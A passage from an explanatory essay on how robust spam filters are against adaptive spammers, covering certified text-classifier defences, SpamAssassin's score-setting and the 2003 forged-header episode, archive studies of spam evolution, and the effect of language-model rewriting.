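The guarantee also covers an attacker who alters the same few features throughout the training data. It does not cover the attacks that corrupt a spam filter's training mail, because those attacks send whole new messages containing as many words as the attacker likes, which changes far more features than the guarantee allows.

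These experiments involve no spammers and no email. How well a partition would work on email depends on how much redundant evidence a message contains. With 21 ensemble members, a message of 100 different words gives each member about five words, some of them uninformative, such as "now". Grouping words at random would sometimes assign "pills" and "pharmacy" to the same member and leave another with no useful words.

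### From lists of features to running text

Modern text classifiers depend on word order, so researchers had to adapt the proof. RanMASK, which Zeng and others published in 2023, replaces randomly chosen words with a neutral mask and takes a vote over many masked copies. It treats each position in the message as a feature, so its certificate covers replaced words but not inserted ones, because inserting even one word moves every later word to a new position.

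*MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK on AG News, a collection of short news items. As the share of masked words rose from 40% to 90%, the median certified number of words rose from one to five and accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.1%. Some of these figures exceed Levine and Feizi's bound. With half the words visible, for example, the bound certifies no changes, but the reported median is one. The calculation approximates one term, so these figures look more like estimates than strict proofs. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) found that RanMASK lost more accuracy than competing defences and that its masking rate needed careful tuning.

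*Text-CRS* (2023) adds random variation to the order of the words and to the numerical vectors that represent them, to certify classifiers against substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. Its certificate covers some edits of each kind, but not every possible edit of a given size. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) calculate in *CERT-ED* that if the attacker can choose edits freely, the Text-CRS certificate gives no guarantee for texts longer than two words.

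Their own method, CERT-ED, deletes words at random and closes the gaps, so an inserted word no longer throws the rest out of position. With a deletion rate of 90%, each of r inserted words disappears with probability 0.9, and all of them disappear together with probability 0.9^r. When they do, what remains of the message could equally have come from the original. For any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, the condition for a spam verdict has the same form as before: the share of spam votes must be at least 0.5 + D, with

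D = 1 − 0.9^r

For six edits D is 0.47, and for seven it is 0.52. Even a unanimous vote can therefore certify no more than six.

Huang and colleagues tested this on email from a public SpamAssassin collection, with 2,152 messages for training and 2,378 for testing. The messages averaged 228 words. The underlying classifier was RoBERTa, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered mail | Median certificate | Edits covered |
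|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 98.02% | none | none |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 97.65% | 6 words | substitutions |
| CERT-ED, 90% deleted | 97.81% | 6 words | insertions, deletions and substitutions |

CERT-ED lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on the emails. On film reviews it lost more than 5 points, and the median certificate covered only two words. A single "not" can reverse a review, whereas the classifier can evidently recognize most spam from a tenth of its words. At least half of the emails received the largest certificate that a 90% deletion rate permits, so the deletion rate limited their certificates, rather than close votes.

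However, overall accuracy counts blocked legitimate mail and missed spam together, so the 0.2 points could come from either. The medians also combine legitimate mail and spam, but a provider mainly needs certificates for spam.

Huang and colleagues also ran five existing attacks on a sample of the emails. The unprotected classifier's accuracy fell to between 36% and 95%, depending on the attack, while CERT-ED's stayed between 94% and 96%. They counted an attack as a failure if it had not succeeded within ten minutes, which favours slow classifiers but does not affect the certificates.

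### Deleting more from longer messages

A fixed deletion rate suits messages of average length. From a message of 1,000 words, a filter could delete far more than 90% and still have enough left to judge it, which would allow a larger certificate. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with length. In the simpler of their two versions, the rate for a message of n words is

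1 − m/n

where m is the average number of words to keep, and the rate never falls below a chosen minimum. If m is 22, the filter deletes about 90% of a 228-word message and 97.8% of a 1,000-word one. At a fixed rate of 97.8%, a unanimous vote could certify 31 edits.

The guarantee is harder to prove because the spammer can change the deletion rate by lengthening or shortening the message. The researchers bound the damage by assuming the least favourable classifier consistent with the observed votes, which makes the calculation a version of the knapsack problem. The filter then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given total. The second version, AdaptDel+, groups training texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group.

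Across SpamAssassin mail and three other collections, the two versions increased the average certificate by more than 50% compared with RanMASK and CERT-ED, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. The improvement was especially large on the spam collection. *AdaptDel* also reports that the number of altered texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only roughly five more words. Each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by the size of the vocabulary and the number of places to make the change. In the earlier SpamAssassin test, a certificate of six words covered more than 10³⁸ texts, or between six and seven orders of magnitude per word.

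### When the spammer changes more words than the certificate covers

A certificate that covers up to six changed words gives no assurance if an attacker changes seven. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, attacked RanMASK-style ensembles that hid 80% of the words. At that rate, the strict bound certifies at most three changes. Their attacker replaced important words with synonyms until the verdict changed.

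| Text | Accuracy before attack | Successful attacks | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews | 79.0% | 92.0% | 2.5 |
| Full film reviews | 85.5% | 56.0% | 14.3 |
| News items | 91.0% | 87.5% | 11.0 |

The attacker chose the words by studying the underlying classifier instead of the whole ensemble, so one who studied the ensemble itself might have needed fewer changes. On the other hand, Wang and Jia dropped the usual requirement that the altered text keep its meaning, and some of the altered text reads badly ("promiscuous to see" for "easy to see").

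EnsembleSHAP itself does not prevent such attacks. It identifies the words responsible for a verdict by giving each word the score

(1/d) × the share of subsets containing the word that voted for the verdict

where d is the number of words in the text. The ensemble has already cast these votes, so the scores take only about 0.03 seconds to calculate. An attacker can flip only those subsets that include at least one of his altered words, which tends to push up the scores of those words. Wang and Jia turn this into a certificate of another kind. If an attacker changes the verdict with no more than a stated number of altered words, at least a calculable number of them must appear among the highest-scoring words.

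In practice, the ten highest-scoring words included 84% of the altered words in the single sentences, 53% in the news items and 29% in the full reviews. A mail provider could use such a list to investigate spam that readers have reported. The list is less useful for finding unreported spam, because every accepted message has highest-scoring words, whether or not a spammer put them there.

A designer can also certify a filter against more changes by requiring less than a majority of spam votes to block a message. Wang and Jia's defence for chatbots uses this rule and rejects a request if more than 10% of its shortened versions look harmful. If a spam filter deletes 90% of the words before each vote, r inserted words leave at least 0.9^r of the original spam votes in place. A 50% threshold therefore tolerates 6 inserted words if the original vote was unanimous, and a 10% threshold tolerates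 21. But the lower threshold also blocks any legitimate message if more than 10% of its shortened versions look like spam.

Even 21 words are few compared with what a spammer can append. *PhishSigma++* (2026) tested phishing filters on emails padded with legitimate text that made up as much as 80% of the body. For a 228-word message, that means adding 912 words. Performance collapsed for filters that relied heavily on the text, including SpamBayes. No certificate discussed here comes close to covering that much padding.

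A spammer can also get around a certificate by writing a new advertisement, because the certificate covers only texts within a few edits of a message that the filter already recognizes as spam. It doesn't cover a message that the filter misjudged from the start, and a spammer needs only one such message to send to everyone. AdaptDel adds that the number of edits is only a rough measure of whether a text has kept its meaning.

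Computation is a further obstacle. CERT-ED and AdaptDel run the neural network 1,000 times to classify a message and another 4,000 times to certify the result. A provider could skip the certification, since the protection comes from the vote and the certificate only measures it, but would still need the first 1,000 runs. The linear filters described earlier need one short sum per message.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes for robustness certificates that need less computation and whose error rate is limited on average over many inputs. In its experiments, insertions were the only text edits that could be certified effectively. An average guarantee suits random errors better than spam, because a spammer can look for a message on which the substitute is wrong.

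## What extra words cost a spammer, and what deployed filters show

Even weights may force a spammer to change thirty words instead of ten, but this protects users only if the extra twenty words cost him something. Suppose a share d of his messages gets past the filter, a share r of the people who receive one buy the product, and each sale earns him v. If a message costs c to send, his profit per message is

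d × r × v − c

A disguise raises d, but it may also raise c and lower r by making the offer harder to read or trust. In an invented example, a disguise that raises d from 10% to 40% and leaves c unchanged pays as long as more than a quarter of the usual buyers still buy. The number of changed words is not in the formula and matters only through its effect on r and c, which depends on the kind of change.

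### Adding words, disguising them, and finding out which ones count

Appending good words to spam adds little to the cost of sending it and leaves the offer itself unchanged. A program appends the words, and each word with the space after it takes up about six bytes. Thirty extra words therefore add about 180 bytes to each copy, or 180 megabytes to a mailing of a million. A defence that raises the number of good words a spammer needs from ten to thirty barely reduces the spammer's profit.

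Disguising the sales words hurts a spammer more than adding extra words does, because the customer has to decipher them. The disguise can also raise the message's spam score. SpamAssassin's *Some Tips on Avoiding False Positives, For Senders* warns legitimate senders not to space out the letters of key words or put punctuation in odd places, because these tricks are far more common in spam. If a filter gives "pills" a weight of 4.6 and disguised words in general a weight of 3, misspelling "pills" lowers the score by only 1.6.

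The developers also tell senders to check the points listed beside each rule and rephrase only the sentences that triggered high-scoring rules, because the rules mostly ignore synonyms. A newsletter editor can use this advice, but a spammer who follows it is carrying out the worst-case attack. He can do so on his own computer, because anyone can download SpamAssassin with its default scores, but he will not know which words a particular installation has learned from its users' mail.

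Keeping a filter secret slows this research, but spammers can still test messages against it. SpamAssassin's founder, Mason (2004), pointed out in *Spam* that a spammer can open an account at AOL, Yahoo, Hotmail or Gmail and send himself test messages. For other closed filters, he can look for an internet provider that uses them. SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* describes how AOL secretly used shared fingerprints of known spam to recognize copies, and spammers began adding random text, which changes the fingerprint. SpamAssassin's developers first assumed that the random text was meant to defeat open-source systems of the same kind. Later they saw the documentation of a spam-sending program, which named AOL's system as the target. They believe that the spammers had discovered AOL's system by trial and error, possibly with test accounts.

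A spammer has to acquire this knowledge only once per filter and can then use it in every copy he sends. Lowd and Meek assume 100,000 test messages for a mailing of 10 million, so testing adds 1% to the volume. If the makers of spam-sending software do the research, their customers share the cost.

Many spammers do no research at all. According to SpamAssassin, a rule that looks for "My Wife, Jody", a phrase from a 1990s chain letter, was still matching new spam years later. Most spammers did not write their own software, so a rule that detected a quirk of a program could work well for several months, until the maker fixed the program and customers upgraded. Some kept using old versions for years. The full-knowledge attacker in the simulations is much stronger than these spammers. However, changing the words of an advertisement requires no new software, so a word filter probably won't stay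 effective for as long as a rule that detects a program's quirk.

### How SpamAssassin's developers set the scores

SpamAssassin's default scores, with an E of 0.601 in the 2010 experiments, are a well-documented example of fairly even weights in a deployed filter. SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes how the developers chose them for version 3.1.0. About fifteen volunteers sorted roughly a million of their own messages into spam and legitimate mail, ran all the tests on them, and submitted the results. A learning program then searched for the scores that correctly classified the most messages. The developers posted the proposed scores, collected votes and comments, and made adjustments by hand until everyone was satisfied. They did this infrequently because it took so much work.

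SpamAssassin's *Running the Perceptron to generate scores* says there were four sets of scores because some installations switch off the word filter, the network tests, or both. The program trained on 90% of the messages and kept the rest for testing.

Before 2004, the learning program was a genetic algorithm, which mixes and alters many candidate sets of scores and keeps the best. It took several hours. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, replaced it with a perceptron that needed about 15 seconds. For each message, his program adds up the weights of the matching tests and a constant called the bias, and converts the sum into a spam probability y. It then changes the weight of every matching test by

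2 × y × (1 − y) × (target − y) / (m + 1)

The target is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, m is the number of tests the message matches, and 2 is the default learning rate. If a spam message matches four tests and y is 0.5, each of the four weights rises by 0.05. If y is already 0.95, each rises by less than 0.001. When strong tests have already brought y close to the target, weak tests that match the same message therefore gain almost no weight. The same effect keeps the weights of weak words small in logistic regression.

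The program also guards against blocking legitimate mail. By default, it enters a legitimate message 1 + 2m times in the training set, so one that matches three spam tests counts seven times. At the end, it rescales the weights to fit the filter's threshold:

score = −threshold × weight / bias

With a threshold of 5 and a bias of −4, a weight of 2 becomes a score of 2.5.

Stern included an option to keep scores from getting too high. It multiplies all the weights and the bias by a constant slightly below 1 before each pass through the messages. The option is off by default, so unless the developers turned it on, something else must have made the released scores even, such as the developers' manual adjustments.

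Learned scores sometimes look wrong when a test is viewed alone. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains why a message that the word filter rates 80% likely to be spam can receive more points for that rating than a message rated 99% likely. The second message usually matches many other tests as well, so the learning program can lower the score for the 99% rating to reduce the risk to legitimate mail and still catch the spam. But a spammer who avoids the other tests may get a message through despite a 99% rating.

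SpamAssassin's developers have long presented this reliance on many tests as protection. *The #1 Enterprise Open-Source Spam Filter* claims that the variety makes it harder for spammers to find one aspect to work around, and elsewhere the developers call the combined score "terribly difficult to fool". Neither source tests its claim, and by 2003 spammers had found the score quite easy to fool.

### The forged headers of 2003

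Version 2.50 of SpamAssassin subtracted points for signs of legitimate mail, such as a header naming a mail program that spammers rarely used. A genetic algorithm chose the scores within set limits. The basic limit was 3 points, which the developers multiplied by 1.5 for the best spam tests and by 2.2 for the best tests of legitimate mail, so the largest scores were 4.5 and −6.6. A header naming the mail program Mutt could subtract up to 6.4 points, more than the 5 needed to mark a message as spam, and anyone can add such a header.

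In March 2003 a contributor warned of this in a SpamAssassin bug report, *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores*, and proposed adding more tests for legitimate mail to divide the negative points among them, "with no single rule making an easy whitelist tool for spammers". Kolcz and Teo's paper made the same argument for even weights six years later. Users soon added examples of forged messages to the bug report, and one reported spam whose total score was below zero. The news site LWN, in *SpamAssassin 2.54* (2003), described a "curious flood of mail composed simultaneously with mutt and pine", which are separate email programs that people don't use together to write one message.

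The developers generated new scores with tighter limits. They proposed a limit of −3 for most tests of legitimate mail and allowed larger negative scores only for the word filter and for tests that were hard or legally risky to forge. They also added a test for messages that name several mail programs. They released the result in May as version 2.54. Van Dinter and Mason told users in *News* that spammers had been targeting the negative scores.

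Before the release, the developers compared the old and new scores on a collection that was a month and a half old. Daniel Quinlan, one of the developers, also tried them on 158 spam messages that earlier 2.5 versions had missed.

| | Old scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught, older collection (12,036 spam messages) | 87.69% | 86.67% |
| Legitimate messages blocked, older collection (17,697 messages) | 4 | 5 |
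| Average score of the 158 missed spam messages | 4.47 | 5.54 |
| Number of these with a score below zero | 13 | 0 |

Of the 158 messages, the number that still got through apparently fell from 94 to 64. Quinlan called these false positives, but all 158 messages were spam, and the averages are consistent with counting them as missed spam. Detection of older spam fell by one percentage point, but the filter caught more of the spam that had previously evaded it.

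This is the closest thing to field evidence that lowering the largest weights helps against spammers who have learned them, but it is weak. The 158 messages were in the test because the old version had missed them, so almost any new set of scores would have caught some. The spammers also had not yet seen the new scores.

The episode also shows that a cap achieves little when additions take almost no effort. A spam message that scores 9 needs one forged header worth −6.4 to get below 5, or two worth −3 each. Typing two headers is no harder than typing one, and spammers were already doing it. For version 2.60 the developers decided to drop every test for legitimate mail that spammers could easily forge, and they eventually removed these tests without trying to balance them. One developer considered such tests "pretty much impossible as long as we are so popular".

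### Fifty-three filters on recorded mail

Ensembles have a better record on real mail, but only for accuracy. In *On-line Spam Filter Fusion*, Lynam and Cormack (2006) combined the recorded outputs of 53 spam filters as if they had been running side by side. Seventeen organizations had built the filters for the 2005 TREC evaluation, where the filters processed 318,482 messages from four sources in order of arrival, learning the correct label after each one.

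The simplest combination was a vote. Averaging the scores was harder because each filter used its own scale. For a filter that gave a message the score s, Lynam and Cormack therefore calculated

L = log (earlier spam messages scoring s or less / earlier legitimate messages scoring s or more)

with a small constant added to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. If 400 earlier spam messages scored no higher than the new message and 20 legitimate ones scored no lower, L is the logarithm of 20, or 3.0. They then averaged L over the filters. In two further versions, a support vector machine or logistic regression learned from earlier mail how much weight to give each filter.

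| Method | Spam missed when 0.1% of legitimate mail is blocked |
|---|---|
| Best single filter | 3.78% |
| Vote | 1.66% |
| Average of L | 1.78% |
| Support vector machine | 1.29% |
| Logistic regression | 1.20% |

These figures are for a blocking rate that a mail provider might accept, unlike AUC10%. Few providers would run 53 filters on every message, but about half of the filters did as well as all 53, and even two could be enough. On the largest of the four collections, a pair that Lynam and Cormack chose using another person's mail missed 4.4% of the spam, compared with 10.3% for the best single filter. None of the groups chosen in this way included the filter that did best alone. The independently designed filters evidently made different mistakes, which bagged copies of one learning algorithm are less likely to do.

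The spammers who sent this mail were trying to get past the filters of their day, not the combined filter, so the results can't show how many more words it would have forced them to change. Filters trained on the same mail will treat many of the same words as signs of legitimate mail, and one appended paragraph of those words could lower the spam scores from most of the filters at once. These filters were also given the correct label for every message, which deployed filters rarely are.

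### Which tricks spammers gave up

Spam archives record how spammers behaved over the years. Pu and Webb (2006) tracked how often SpamAssassin's tests matched archived spam from month to month. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007.

| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Trick died out | 48% of tests | 51% |
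| Trick persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Mixed or strongly fluctuating | 39% | 18% |

Pu and Webb had not published their rules for sorting the tests, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. These rules also count a trick as extinct if it was absent for nearly the whole period, so the share of tricks that spammers took up and then abandoned must be lower than 51%.

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Tests new to a release matched the most spam around the time that release came out, and less spam later. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers notice when a filter detects their tricks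 and then use those tricks less.

That is plausible, but developers write tests for tricks that are common at the time, and some of those tricks would have fallen out of use anyway. Pu and Webb found that the use of HTML code to disguise text began to decline at the end of 2003. SpamAssassin's tests for it appeared in 2004, so they cannot have started the decline, although other filters may have.

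Some tricks even became more common after filters began to detect them. Illegal characters in subject lines spread after SpamAssassin started checking for them in 2003, and declined only after 2008. Evenly spread weights may contribute to this, because a spammer has little reason to drop a trick that adds one point towards a threshold of five, especially if it helps against other filters.

Spammers also did not all change their methods at the same time. The 2009 release was the best match for 60% of the spam from early 2010, but the 2007 release was still the best match for more than 15%. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were using old software or still believed in old tricks. The messages came from trap addresses, which collect whatever spammers send, so the data cannot show which messages reached readers elsewhere. By 2013 the same archive had grown to 5.1 million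 messages, and Wang, Irani and Pu used it that year to follow longer trends in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*.

### Training a filter year by year

Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) used this archive in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, a University of Oregon master's thesis supervised by Lowd, to train a separate logistic regression filter on each year's spam from 2000 and test it on the other years up to 2016. The filter from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001. Those from 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well on nearly all years.

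This is only limited evidence that filters hold up as they age, because the legitimate mail was the same in every year. It came from the Enron collection, mostly from 2000 and 2001, and a filter can do well on such data by recognizing Enron's mail, whatever the spam looks like. The thesis notes that "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of legitimate mail, and that the strong weights on character encodings in later spam may be due to the age of the Enron messages.

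The thesis also tested retraining against an attacker who adapts. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda divided the mail into ten batches and trained a filter on the first. A simulated spammer with full knowledge of that filter then altered the spam in the second batch, the filter was retrained, and the cycle repeated with each later batch. Each change had a random cost between 1 and 3, and the spammer had a budget of 10, 15 or 20 per message. A budget of 10 allowed between three and ten changes. The experiment ran on 500 data sets, with the filter set to block 3% or 5% of legitimate mail.

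When the spammer removed words, the filter trained on every altered batch up to that point did best, while the one trained on all the unaltered batches gradually got worse. When the spammer added words, the two filters did about equally well, so training on earlier attacks gave no clear advantage against this lower-cost change. The experiment used real spam, but the attacks and their costs were artificial.

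### When rewriting takes no labour

Paul Graham's essays helped to popularize word-based filters. In *So Far, So Good*, he thought that rewriting advertisements in less spammy language was the only strategy, of those he considered, that was likely to beat these filters, but he expected the work to deter most spammers. A mortgage advertiser would have to avoid "mortgage", "lenders" and "refinance", which Graham's filter gave spam probabilities of 99.95%, 98.62% and 96.12%. As logarithms of the odds, these are weights of 7.6, 4.3 and 3.2. The advertiser would also need euphemisms that no earlier mortgage spammer had used, since the filter would have learned those. Graham thought filters had shifted the burden of evading them from the few clever people who write spam software to the many less clever people who write the spam.

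Language models have removed most of that burden. A spammer can use one to rewrite his advertisement in seconds, or to produce a different version for each group of recipients. The archive studies stop at 2016 or earlier, so they contain no evidence on how well this works.

A model that can rewrite a whole message weakens the case for even weights, which force a spammer to change more words. For a person, changing twenty words of a 200-word message is about twice as much work as changing ten, but a model that rewrites all 200 does the same work in both cases. The spammer still has to find a version that gets through. If one version in 20 does, he needs 20 attempts on average, and if a better filter lets through only one in 100, he needs 100. If he has an account to test on, either number of attempts is tiny compared with a mailing of a million.

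Spreading weight evenly across words may not lower the success rate of such rewriting much, because it helps mainly against a spammer who knows which words have the largest weights.

The offer itself also limits how far a spammer can change the wording. An advertisement that doesn't mention mortgages, loans, lenders, interest or houses will sell few mortgages. If a filter has learned all the ordinary ways of making an offer, the spammer has to be vague, which lowers r, the share of recipients who buy. This is another reason to give weight to synonyms, besides the word swaps that Li and Vorobeychik studied.

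### Evidence that rewording leaves in place

Rewording a message does not change where it comes from. SpamAssassin also uses public blocklists, the sender's past record and shared databases of reported spam. Its developers consider some tests of how a message was delivered practically impossible to evade. For example, a spammer who sends through other people's home computers always risks having those computers' addresses added to a blocklist.

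Points of this kind force a spammer to remove more of the word evidence. Suppose a message matches six word tests worth 1 point each, and the threshold is 5. The spammer must evade two of the tests to get it through. If a blocklist adds 3 points that he can't remove, the message scores 9 and he must evade five. The operator's threshold matters just as much. SpamAssassin's documentation describes the default of 5 as "quite aggressive" and suited to a single user. If a provider raises it to 8 to protect legitimate mail, the spammer again has to evade only two tests to get the 9-point message through.

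The studies of old spam leave out this protection. Calais Guerra and colleagues had to turn off the blocklist tests because they could not recover the lists' earlier contents, and the analysis in the Oregon thesis was limited almost entirely to the text.

Large providers can combine evidence about words, senders and links on a far greater scale, but they have good reason to hide the details from spammers, as AOL did with its fingerprints. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how much evenly spread word weights contribute to a provider's results.

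No published study compares even and uneven weights in a deployed filter under live attack. A provider could assign mailboxes at random to two versions of its filter and set both to block the same share of legitimate mail. But spammers send the same mailing to both groups, and a disguise that gets past the stronger filter would usually get past the weaker one too. The experiment would show how much spam each version catches, but not how much either adds to a spammer's costs. Measuring that would require spammers who faced only one of the two filters.
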